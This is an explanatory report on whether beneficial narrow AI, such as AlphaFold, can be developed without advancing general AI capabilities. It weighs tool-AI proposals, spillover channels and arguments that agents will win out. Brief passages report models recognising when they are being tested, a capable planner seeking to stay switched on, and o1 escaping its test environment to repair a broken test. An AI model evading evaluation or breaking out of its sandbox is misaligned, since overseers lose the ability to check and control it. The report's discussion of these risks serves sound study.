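# Can beneficial narrow AI be developed without advancing dangerous general capabilities?

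## What the question asks

Most AI today consists of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Some do a single job. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Others, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, do many jobs, including drafting contracts, repairing software, answering medical questions and operating a computer for a user. Some researchers and policy advocates want society to build more single-purpose systems like AlphaFold while holding back general-purpose ones. They expect single-purpose systems to deliver much of what people hope for from AI, such as new medicines, with fewer of the dangers.

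The plan to fund beneficial narrow AI while slowing general AI depends on whether the two can advance separately. If work on protein prediction also makes chatbots more capable, then funding it speeds up the general AI that its backers want to slow. And if nobody can build the next good protein predictor without a strong general model, halting general AI would also stop the medicines that the predictor could help develop.

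Narrow AI here means a system trained to do one task or a small family of tasks. A general-purpose model is trained on very broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. General capability means how well the best general-purpose models do across many kinds of tasks, including planning and acting on their own.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Data enter as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a numerical code for each word, and go through layers of simple units called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless.

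Training changes the weights. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer and computes a single number for the size of the error, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

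The program repeats this over a very large number of examples, until the outputs are good enough or the budget runs out. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

The same procedure can produce a narrow or a broad model, depending on the data and on what counts as a right answer. A network that sees only protein sequences and their measured shapes can learn only about proteins. A language model learns to predict the next word of text from all over the internet. Grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming each help it predict some of that text, so it learns a bit of all of them.

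Developers call this broad first stage pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the steps that usually follow. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good outputs. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer and give the reward automatically. Developers may then add scaffolding, which is ordinary software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The result is an AI agent, and its autonomy is how far it pursues its goal without human direction.

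### Breadth as a matter of degree

There is no sharp line between narrow and general AI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) graded systems by how well they handle situations they have not met before. A noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every possible position ranks lowest, because no situation is new to it. The next level is local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs that were not in the training data. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee; a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks, and in 2019 Chollet found it only in humans and perhaps some other animals.

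A chess program sits low on this scale, however well it plays. Chollet pointed out that developers can give a machine almost any level of skill at one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so that skill is no evidence of what else the machine could learn. People tend to miss this because a human grandmaster, born knowing nothing about chess, must have general ability to have learned it.

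A protein-structure predictor is harder to classify. Most people would call it narrow, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 among general-purpose systems because scientists can adapt models of this type to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing certain short protein-like rings. These tasks form a family within one science, which fits the definition of narrow AI given above. The disagreement shows that whether a system counts as narrow depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of a task.

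Coding models raise a different problem, because their purpose is narrow but their abilities usually are not. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observed that the best models at programming also know about Roman history and home cooking, which programmers don't need from them. Programming is also an unusually broad specialism, since someone who can write software can use it to analyse data, control machines or train other neural networks. A company can also use a general model for a narrow product, such as a customer-service chat window that answers only questions about parcels. Only the model's breadth, not the product's, matters when judging what the model's development has advanced.

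A chatbot that acts as an agent is at the far end, combining breadth with autonomy. These properties are separate. A chess program can play a whole game without human help, so it has plenty of autonomy, but only within chess. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has breadth but little autonomy.

Even the broadest models are better at some tasks than others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a scale for mathematics but scored 164 on the matching scale for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Legislators who want to regulate general-purpose models have to choose a cut-off for how broad a model's abilities must be, even though those abilities are uneven.

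### Which general capabilities people call dangerous

Autonomous action comes first on most lists of dangerous capabilities. A person who uses a program step by step can catch a mistake before it does harm, but has less chance to do so when an agent takes hundreds of steps unsupervised. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet cause this, though they were improving in relevant skills. It also noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a safety test may miss what a model can do.

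Research on AI itself worries people because AI systems that do much of the work of building better AI systems could speed up progress beyond what companies and governments can oversee. The full version of this feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The loop has already begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic, a leading developer, with unusual access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according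 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Help with weapons and hacking is a more familiar danger, because the harm comes from people misusing the system. A model that finds software flaws for developers to fix can also find them for attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

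Some of these dangers depend on breadth more than others. Michaud and colleagues suggest that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills. If so, a narrow system would pose little risk of escaping control. But finding software flaws and designing toxins are specialised skills that a narrow system could in principle have, so making a system narrow does not guarantee that it will be safe or beneficial.

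### General AI in December 2026

General-purpose models are improving quickly, most clearly at work that a computer can check. METR tracks this with the time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In METR's original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data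 in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score highest. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Newsroom America also reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

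### Four channels from narrow to general

In economics, a spillover is a benefit that one project's research or spending gives to another project that did not pay for it. A narrow AI project could produce spillovers for general AI through four channels.

Ideas and methods are the most obvious way that narrow AI work could advance general capabilities. Developers train narrow and general networks by the same basic procedure, so a technique that makes one learn faster may work for the other. For example, the transformer is a network design that can weigh which parts of its input matter most for interpreting the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits it with large improvements in translation, image recognition and speech recognition before it became the basis of most leading general-purpose models. Other ideas are too specialized to transfer, such as a component that encodes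 the geometry of protein chains, which has no evident use in a chatbot. The chance that a narrow project will advance general capabilities therefore depends largely on whether it needs new learning methods or can apply existing ones to new data.

Narrow and general projects also share chips, programming tools and trained people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers of narrow systems often want the same chips. Because of this overlap, a narrow project can either slow general AI development or help it. An engineer who works on weather forecasting this year is not working on chatbots, but in five years may have moved to a chatbot company with skills learned on the weather project.

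Narrow AI can also advance general capabilities less directly, through money and demand. If the maker of a profitable narrow product also develops general models, some of the revenue can fund them. The product's success may persuade investors to put money into AI more broadly. Its orders for chips help to pay for the factories and designs behind the next generation of chips, which every developer can then buy. None of this requires technical overlap between the narrow system and a general one, so even a project that produces no new technical knowledge could contribute.

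The last channel is the use of a narrow system as part of a general one. An agent built on a language model does not need to predict protein shapes itself if it can send a sequence to a program that does and read the answer. The combined system can then do something the language model alone could not, without any retraining. Here the general system benefits from the finished product itself, whereas a research idea can spread even if its inventors never release the system they built with it.

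A channel from narrow work to general capabilities can exist but have very little effect. Developers of general AI have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, so a university group that trains a small model to spot crop disease adds next to nothing to the demand for chips. The same group could matter a good deal if it published a much better training method. A funder would want to know how much sooner a given level of general capability arrives because of the narrow project, compared with a world in which the money went elsewhere. Evidence that developers of general AI once borrowed something from a narrow project does not answer that question, since somebody else might have found the same thing a few months later.

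### The dependence that runs the other way

All four channels run from narrow AI to general AI, but narrow AI may also need general AI. In 2025 Michaud and colleagues wrote that the most competent systems in any domain were general ones, and that developers typically made specialised models by training a general model further on the task, with some notable exceptions. Another common method, distillation, trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so somebody has to build the teacher first.

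This may only be a matter of convenience, since starting from an existing model is cheap and a developer without that option might reach the same result with more work. But some narrow skills may build on simpler ones that only broad training supplies. Michaud and colleagues found an effect of this kind in an artificial puzzle that they call fairly contrived. They also gave a real-world counterexample, a self-driving car, which does not need to train on a vast body of text. How much a narrow skill depends on broad training probably varies a great deal from one task to another.

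Separability is the degree to which narrow AI and general capability can each advance without the other. It can be high in one direction and low in the other. Suppose a new drug-design model contributes nothing to general AI but can only be made by fine-tuning a strong general model. A charity could fund the drug-design model without worrying about spillovers, because the general model already exists. A government that wanted to stop the training of stronger general models would face a harder choice, because future drug-design models would stop improving too. Now suppose instead that the narrow model doesn't need a general one, but the research behind it yields a better way to train any network. The government could exempt the narrow model from a halt on general training, but the charity would have reason to hesitate, because its funding could help advance general AI.

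## The case for building narrow AI and holding back general AI

Several writers on AI risk want society to build narrow AI and hold back general AI. Their case grew out of an older proposal to limit what AI does on its own, but not how broad its abilities are.

### Tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to make future superhuman AI "friendly" by giving it goals that suit humanity. One objection, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that the institute had neglected a safer design, which Karnofsky called a tool.

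The example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and try again. Google Maps has no goal of its own that it would further by tricking someone into taking a particular road.

Karnofsky then described tools and agents as two-step procedures that share their first step. Both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then shows people that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software.

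Karnofsky's proposed "tool-AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would have broad abilities but would not act autonomously. He hoped it would be useful enough to help work out how to build a friendly agent. The proposal introduced the idea that developers could leave out the dangerous part of a powerful system and keep most of its usefulness, but it was not yet a case for narrow AI because the system would still be general.

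In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, classed the proposal as a kind of "oracle", a system that answers questions about what to do. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection and argued that the institute's oracles were different because they were confined agents with goals of their own. Other readers doubted that human review would protect anyone. One imagined a tool that reports a plan for peace on earth, which the user approves by pressing Enter, and two years later only crickets are left alive. People can't review a plan well if they can't follow the reasoning behind it, and some software was already hard to follow in 2012. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms.

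Readers also predicted that people would build agents anyway because agents are faster and more convenient, much as taking a taxi to the airport is easier than finding the way with a map. They were right about the demand. Developers now routinely add scaffolding to a language model so that it acts for its user, so turning a broad tool into a broad agent takes only some ordinary programming.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

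The fullest recent version of the case is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Keep the Future Human* proposes restricting systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which it defines as AGI. Generality covers adaptability as well as breadth, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. Full AGI would match or exceed the most capable humans on all three properties.

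Aguirre singles out this combination because it makes people so effective. A system with all three properties could replace a worker outright, whereas today's software usually takes over part of the job. A far more capable version could replace whole companies or governments, and Aguirre argues that nobody could control it. He asks governments to prevent such systems, chiefly by limiting computing power and imposing stricter liability, and to encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three properties.

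The first three systems in the table below are examples from *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on what to build instead. This report classifies the other four, which the chapter does not cover, using the same scheme.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Only within the game | Low | High |
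| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Driverless car | High | Low | High, at driving |
| Chatbot built on a leading model | Low | High | High |
| Agent built on the same model | High | High | High |

AlphaFold is an easy case because it only predicts a protein's shape when given its sequence. A driverless car has two of the properties, since it must make good decisions continuously without human input, but it can only drive. A tool can still be dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* allows systems with two of the properties but warns that they carry more risk and will take major efforts to manage.

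The chatbot is a harder case for the scheme, because scaffolding can supply the autonomy it lacks. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, and the major companies were already concentrating on it. A developer who trains a broad, highly competent model without autonomy is relying on everyone with access to the model not to add it. A narrow system is more robust. If somebody wrapped AlphaFold in software that let it run unsupervised for a year, it would still only predict the shapes of proteins. This is a good reason for developers to hold back generality in particular, although Aguirre does not go that far. He would permit broad systems that only answer questions, as well as general systems that are no better than humans.

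*Keep the Future Human* would also permit composite systems, in which several AI components and some ordinary software work together under human supervision. No component would be close to AGI, though the whole system might be broad and highly capable. The safeguard is a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide for other dangerous machinery. Mathematical proof might supply the reason. In 2025 this worked only for fairly short programs and simple properties, but Aguirre expected AI-powered proof software to extend it. Without such guarantees, composite systems are a weak point in the plan. Even some supporters of narrow AI concede that many narrow systems calling on one another could come to behave like the general agent they were supposed to replace.

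### From narrowness to safety

Proponents argue that narrow systems are safer because they lack the knowledge needed to plan an escape from human control. A machine pursuing almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on and acquires more resources, so a good enough planner might seek both without being asked. But to plan this way, it would need to represent itself, the people who could switch it off, and what those people would believe if it misled them. AlphaFold can't form such a plan because it has no representation of any of these, and its training data contain nothing about operators or computers.

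This argument is convincing for AlphaFold but less so for some other narrow systems. A driverless car has to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do. A system trained only to persuade would need a detailed model of human beliefs, and a military developer might train a weapon to avoid being disabled. What a system represents matters more than how many tasks it performs, though the two are usually related. The argument also covers only loss of control, not deliberate misuse.

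*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize competition on the future of AI, also favors narrow AI, but its argument doesn't depend on AI having motives. It warns of a machine that can add to its skills without limit. The essay names two obstacles to building one, which are catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it trains on new ones, and the difficulty of extracting causes and formulas from raw observations. Overcoming both would let a single system keep accumulating abilities, as a narrow system does not, and it could be dangerous even if it had no feelings or wishes.

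The case for narrow AI also depends on the claim that many narrow systems together could deliver most of what people want, because safety alone would not justify a choice that left people much worse off. *Keep the Future Human* points out that some of the most capable AI systems, including those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are fairly narrow. On this view, the nuclear physicists and medical researchers we already have need better tools more than they need artificial colleagues. Ordinary technology offers some support for the claim, since specialised machines such as cars and aeroplanes have changed life more than anyone in the seventeenth century could have expected, even though each has a limited use.

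However, specialised systems do not always stay separate. *Book Review* (2019), which discusses Eric Drexler's proposal for superintelligent AI services, observed that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs and saw no reason to write one that did both jobs. Language models have since learned to translate along with hundreds of other skills, because training on a broad range of data turned out to be a convenient way to produce a translator.

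Biologists had identified protein folding as a problem decades before AlphaFold, and they agreed on what would count as a solution. This counts against another objection, that without general AI nobody would know which narrow systems to build. In an interview with a Google colleague, published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company looks for problems that amount to a search through an enormous number of combinations. It also looks for a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, like the score in a game, and enough data or a simulator that can generate more. Somebody has to notice that a problem fits this description, and Hassabis called asking the right question the hardest part of science.

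Defenders of narrow AI answer that general AI would speed up the search for good questions, but that people can also find them. This answer works while there is a backlog of known problems, and there seems to be one, since Hassabis mentions fusion, weather and materials design. It works less well for discoveries that begin with a question nobody has asked. Building each narrow system separately could also cost more than building one general system able to take over the remaining work.

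### Whether breadth is worth the risk

What remains is the claim that breadth adds more danger than benefit. *Keep the Future Human* admits that without AGI the cure for all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". Its answer is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If people wait too long, they can still build general AI later and collect most of the benefits, whereas a catastrophe might leave nobody to try again. Put as a rule, waiting is better when

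(fall in the probability of catastrophe due to waiting) × (loss in a catastrophe) > (benefits lost through the delay)

If general AI could cause human extinction, the loss would be so large that even a small reduction in the risk could justify a long delay in building it. But if safety research makes no progress during the delay, or a less careful developer builds general AI in the meantime, people give up its benefits and still face the same danger.

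Waiting may also do more harm than it seems. According to the essay, almost everyone would still get the rewards of AGI after a wait, but people who die of a curable disease in the meantime would not. A world without general AI might also be worse at dealing with other disasters. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said he would be much more worried about climate, energy and disease if he did not think something like AI was on its way. The case for waiting could still hold, but these harms make it depend on how likely the catastrophe is, and AI developers disagree widely about that.

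### What Hassabis would have preferred

Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has said he would have liked AI to develop in roughly the order that supporters of narrow AI recommend. Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future* quotes him telling the Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold. He expanded on the remark when Cleo Abram read it back to him in April 2026, in Huge Conversations' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have built AGI together in an effort like CERN, the international physics laboratory, making sure they understood each step, which might have taken one or two decades longer. Meanwhile, they would have built many narrow systems, so that people could have had new medicines, materials or sources of energy without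 waiting for AGI.

Hassabis still wants to build general AI. DeepMind's founding plan in 2010 was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and he told the Stanford audience that the first step had always meant building AGI. He expects it around 2030, give or take a year. According to a University of Cambridge page, he has long believed that AGI could be the ultimate general-purpose tool for understanding the universe, and in the interview with Manyika he said that DeepMind continues to "relentlessly push forward" at the frontier. He also sees advantages in the commercial race that replaced his preferred plan, because progress is faster, the public gets to try nearly the newest models, and millions of users expose faults that a company's own testing would miss.

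Hassabis's regret is about order and pace. Aguirre would leave general AI unbuilt until people can show that it is safe, even if that takes a very long time. Hassabis would have kept general research going throughout, and the narrow systems in his plan would have drawn on it. At Stanford he described them as pieces "broken off" from the work on AGI. In Semafor's *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize* (January 2025), he said that deep scientific problems would need specially designed systems for a while, until general models become "truly, fully general". His regret is therefore evidence, from someone well placed to judge, that narrow AI can deliver benefits early. It does not support the idea that narrow AI could do without general research, or that its benefits would be confined to narrow AI. In the Huge Conversations interview he noted that a 5% faster method of multiplying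 matrices, which a specialised search system can look for, would save a great deal of money, given the tens of billions spent on training.

The people who build narrow systems also move on to other work. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company had dissolved the dedicated team, though a spokesperson said many of the moves were more than a year old. Some researchers went to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, and others joined different projects within Google. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced a move to Anthropic. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest where AlphaFold was shown to work, was not surprised by the break-up, because DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success and had passed it. Unlike the pursuit of general AI, a narrow project can reach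 a clear end, and its staff are then free to work on general AI.

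## The case that the benefits and the dangers both come from generality

Critics of the narrow-AI plan think it is impossible. An AI system that could take over almost any job would be enormously useful, and for the same reason it could do almost any kind of harm. Matthew Barnett argues that people worry about general-purpose agents because such agents would do more than anything else to speed up technology, so nobody can remove the danger without also removing some of the usefulness. By this reasoning, AlphaFold is safe mainly because it can do so little.

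Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had money at stake when they wrote their two essays on why general agents are desirable and unstoppable. They founded Mechanize in 2025, and both essays end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The company makes training environments, which are simulated tasks, such as fixing a fault in a software project, that an AI agent practises on while a program grades each attempt. *Junior Software Engineer*, a Mechanize job advertisement, describes the customers as "the leading AI labs". Demand for such environments has grown quickly. According to The Information, annualised revenue at Fleet, a rival, rose from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) described talks in which Google would license Mechanize's technology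 and hire some of its staff. By September Google had completed the deal and Besiroglu was working at DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

### Medicine in a small economy

Supporters of narrow AI often give medicine as their main example of its benefits. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, reply that better medical research would help less than people expect, because the world economy is too small to support the most ambitious treatments. Their chief example is the MRI scanner, which more spending on medical research could not have produced in 1925. Liquid helium cools the scanner's superconducting magnet to near absolute zero, and until the mid-twentieth century there were no reliable plants to make liquid helium or networks to distribute it. A scanner also needs radio electronics that can pick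 up faint signals from protons, and affordable computers to turn those signals into pictures. Such electronics were primitive before the 1940s, and affordable computers arrived in the 1970s.

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it remained a laboratory curiosity until the 1940s, when engineers used wartime expertise in making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber to produce it in bulk. Barnett and colleagues expect that treatments able to extend human life past 120, such as repairing cells molecule by molecule, will likewise depend on industries that do not exist yet. Building those industries takes workers of every kind. AI agents could do those jobs, and factories could add more agents by making more chips, so the workforce could grow as fast as investment allowed.

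The history is good evidence that industries depend on one another, but weaker evidence that the benefits require general AI. MRI scanners reached hospitals after half a century of ordinary economic growth, without AI agents. The example shows that a treatment may have to wait for other industries, and general AI might shorten that wait. But MRI scanners are unusually hard to build. A new drug that existing factories can make needs no new industry, so a narrow system that found one would help patients straight away.

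The penicillin example also gives some support to the other side, because engineers needed help from a few particular industries rather than from a larger economy in general. A government could fund narrow AI for materials, chemical engineering and chip-making to build up the industries that medicine lacks. Barnett and colleagues would answer that the real limit is the shortage of people to run all those factories. They don't quantify that limit, which is a question for formal models of research bottlenecks.

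### A biologist, or a tool for biologists

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants general AI for medicine, but for nearly the opposite reason. Amodei (2024) argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that biology is short of good ideas. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that most of medicine follows from these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

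Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that would do the whole job, inventing methods, choosing experiments, and carrying them out by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. He stresses that he does not mean a tool for analysing data, because sceptics in biology have long complained that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. A system that runs experiments can do both. He guesses that millions of copies would raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that the rise could be a hundredfold, because even a very clever experimenter has to wait for cells to grow and animals to age.

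Amodei and the founders of Mechanize can't both be right about the main bottleneck. If it is a shortage of discoveries, as Amodei argues, a better scientist would help more than a bigger economy. If it is industrial capacity, as Mechanize's founders argue, a million virtual biologists would mostly produce plans that nobody could carry out. Their agreement about general AI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei also leads a company that sells general models.

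His argument does, however, make the link between benefit and danger concrete. A virtual biologist would not need to write novels, so a developer could try to restrict it to biology. That would remove the abilities that worry people least. The model would still have to plan months of work, write software, order materials and direct people, which are most of the abilities that make loss of control possible. It would also know enough about viruses to help someone make a dangerous one.

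AlphaFold complicates this case. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain", because it did much better than decades of careful physical modelling. AlphaFold did this without planning anything or running any experiments. But it learned from protein shapes that biologists had already measured, so it does not resolve the complaint about data. A laboratory could keep people in charge of experiments and give them many tools like AlphaFold. Nobody knows how much of the tenfold increase this would achieve, since the tenfold figure is a guess.

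DeepMind has since moved towards the general approach. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports remarks by DeepMind's research vice-president, Koray Kavukcuoglu, on the company's podcast. The break-up of the AlphaFold team fits a wider change, since DeepMind now relies on one general-purpose system for both science and products instead of keeping separate teams for projects such as nuclear fusion. Agents also control part of its computing budget and already use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model, and the same agents could run experiments in biology. The change shows that a leading builder of narrow systems now favours general ones, but it doesn't prove that science needs a general system, because a company that sells Gemini has commercial reasons to concentrate its staff on it.

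### Why agents beat advisers

Suppose a developer does build a broad system that only gives advice, as Karnofsky proposed in 2012. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that it would lose to systems that act. One reason is speed. If AI makes every other step of a process instant, the person who approves each decision still sets a limit:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the original time that the person takes)

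If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each of a trading firm's trades, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed, while a rival without a supervisor has no such limit.

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked between moves that the program suggested. Gwern reports that by about 2007, players were increasingly winning because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. Once people no longer add anything, armies and firms in competitive markets have strong reasons to remove them from the process.

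Gwern's other reason is that acting improves learning. For example, a program might have to find a boundary on a line of length 1, with "no" on one side and "yes" on the other. If it receives the answers for random points, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the boundary to within a distance ε. If it chooses the points itself, it can halve the remaining gap each time by testing the middle, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one thousandth, that is about 10 points instead of 1,000. The advantage is rarely this large in real problems, but choosing examples generally helps, because most examples in a fixed collection repeat what a network has already learned.

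AlphaGo, the best-known case, began by predicting the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game contained. Gwern also argues that an agent should, with enough training, do at least as well as an adviser, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. He admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

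Large language models fit this argument only partly. Most of their breadth comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, the kind of learning that Gwern expected to fall behind. But much of that text records people pursuing goals, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate an agent after training only on text. Developers have since added extensive training by trial and reward.

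Writers who want to stop the development of superhuman AI accept much of this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to repair a broken test. It also agrees that companies build agents because customers want them.

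Gwern's argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep a broad system safe by only letting it advise. It weakens the case for narrow AI much less, because his best examples, AlphaGo and the trading program, are narrow. Both can gain all the advantages he describes while acting only within one task. Such systems can still do harm within that task. When YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations, it got its largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The lead engineer said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". That influence over users produced both the benefit to YouTube and the danger to them, and it didn't require a broad system.

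To connect autonomy to generality, Gwern borrows an argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each one, and some would change before the software was ready. A system that can learn new tasks by itself avoids this problem. This is a good argument for why companies want general systems, but it doesn't show how much people would lose by automating only the most valuable tasks.

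### Whether anyone can choose

The founders of Mechanize go further in their second essay, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that even if people preferred AI tools to agents that replace workers, they could not keep to that choice, because each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon makes the next. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

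These cases show that a single inventor seldom matters much. Without Bell, Gray would probably have had the telephone patent. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone, so its history is weak evidence of what a determined government could have done. A list of things that two people each invented also omits any technology that was never developed.

Barnett and colleagues therefore look at technologies that people tried to stop. They accept that regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated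 strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Human cloning looks like an exception, but Barnett and colleagues argue that a ban lasting one generation proves little, because cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage.

From this they conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They expect AI agents to offer both kinds. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, whereas vacuum cleaners need a person in every room.

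Three weeks later the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build technology, published Drago's point-by-point reply, *Technocalvinism*. Drago too has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models that work for individual users. He disputes the claim that societies converge on the same inventions, pointing out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although they could have built handcarts. He also objects that the founders began with a claim about technology in general and then narrowed it to technologies with a decisive advantage. If they say that every technology people gave up lacked such an advantage, no evidence could count against their claim.

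Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Wind and solar power once cost far more than fossil fuels, but governments subsidised them because of climate change, and they became cheap as manufacturers gained experience. People can therefore create a substitute where none exists. He wants AI developers to do the same, partly through "AlphaFold for everything", meaning many superhuman tools, each built for a separate field, that could compete with general systems.

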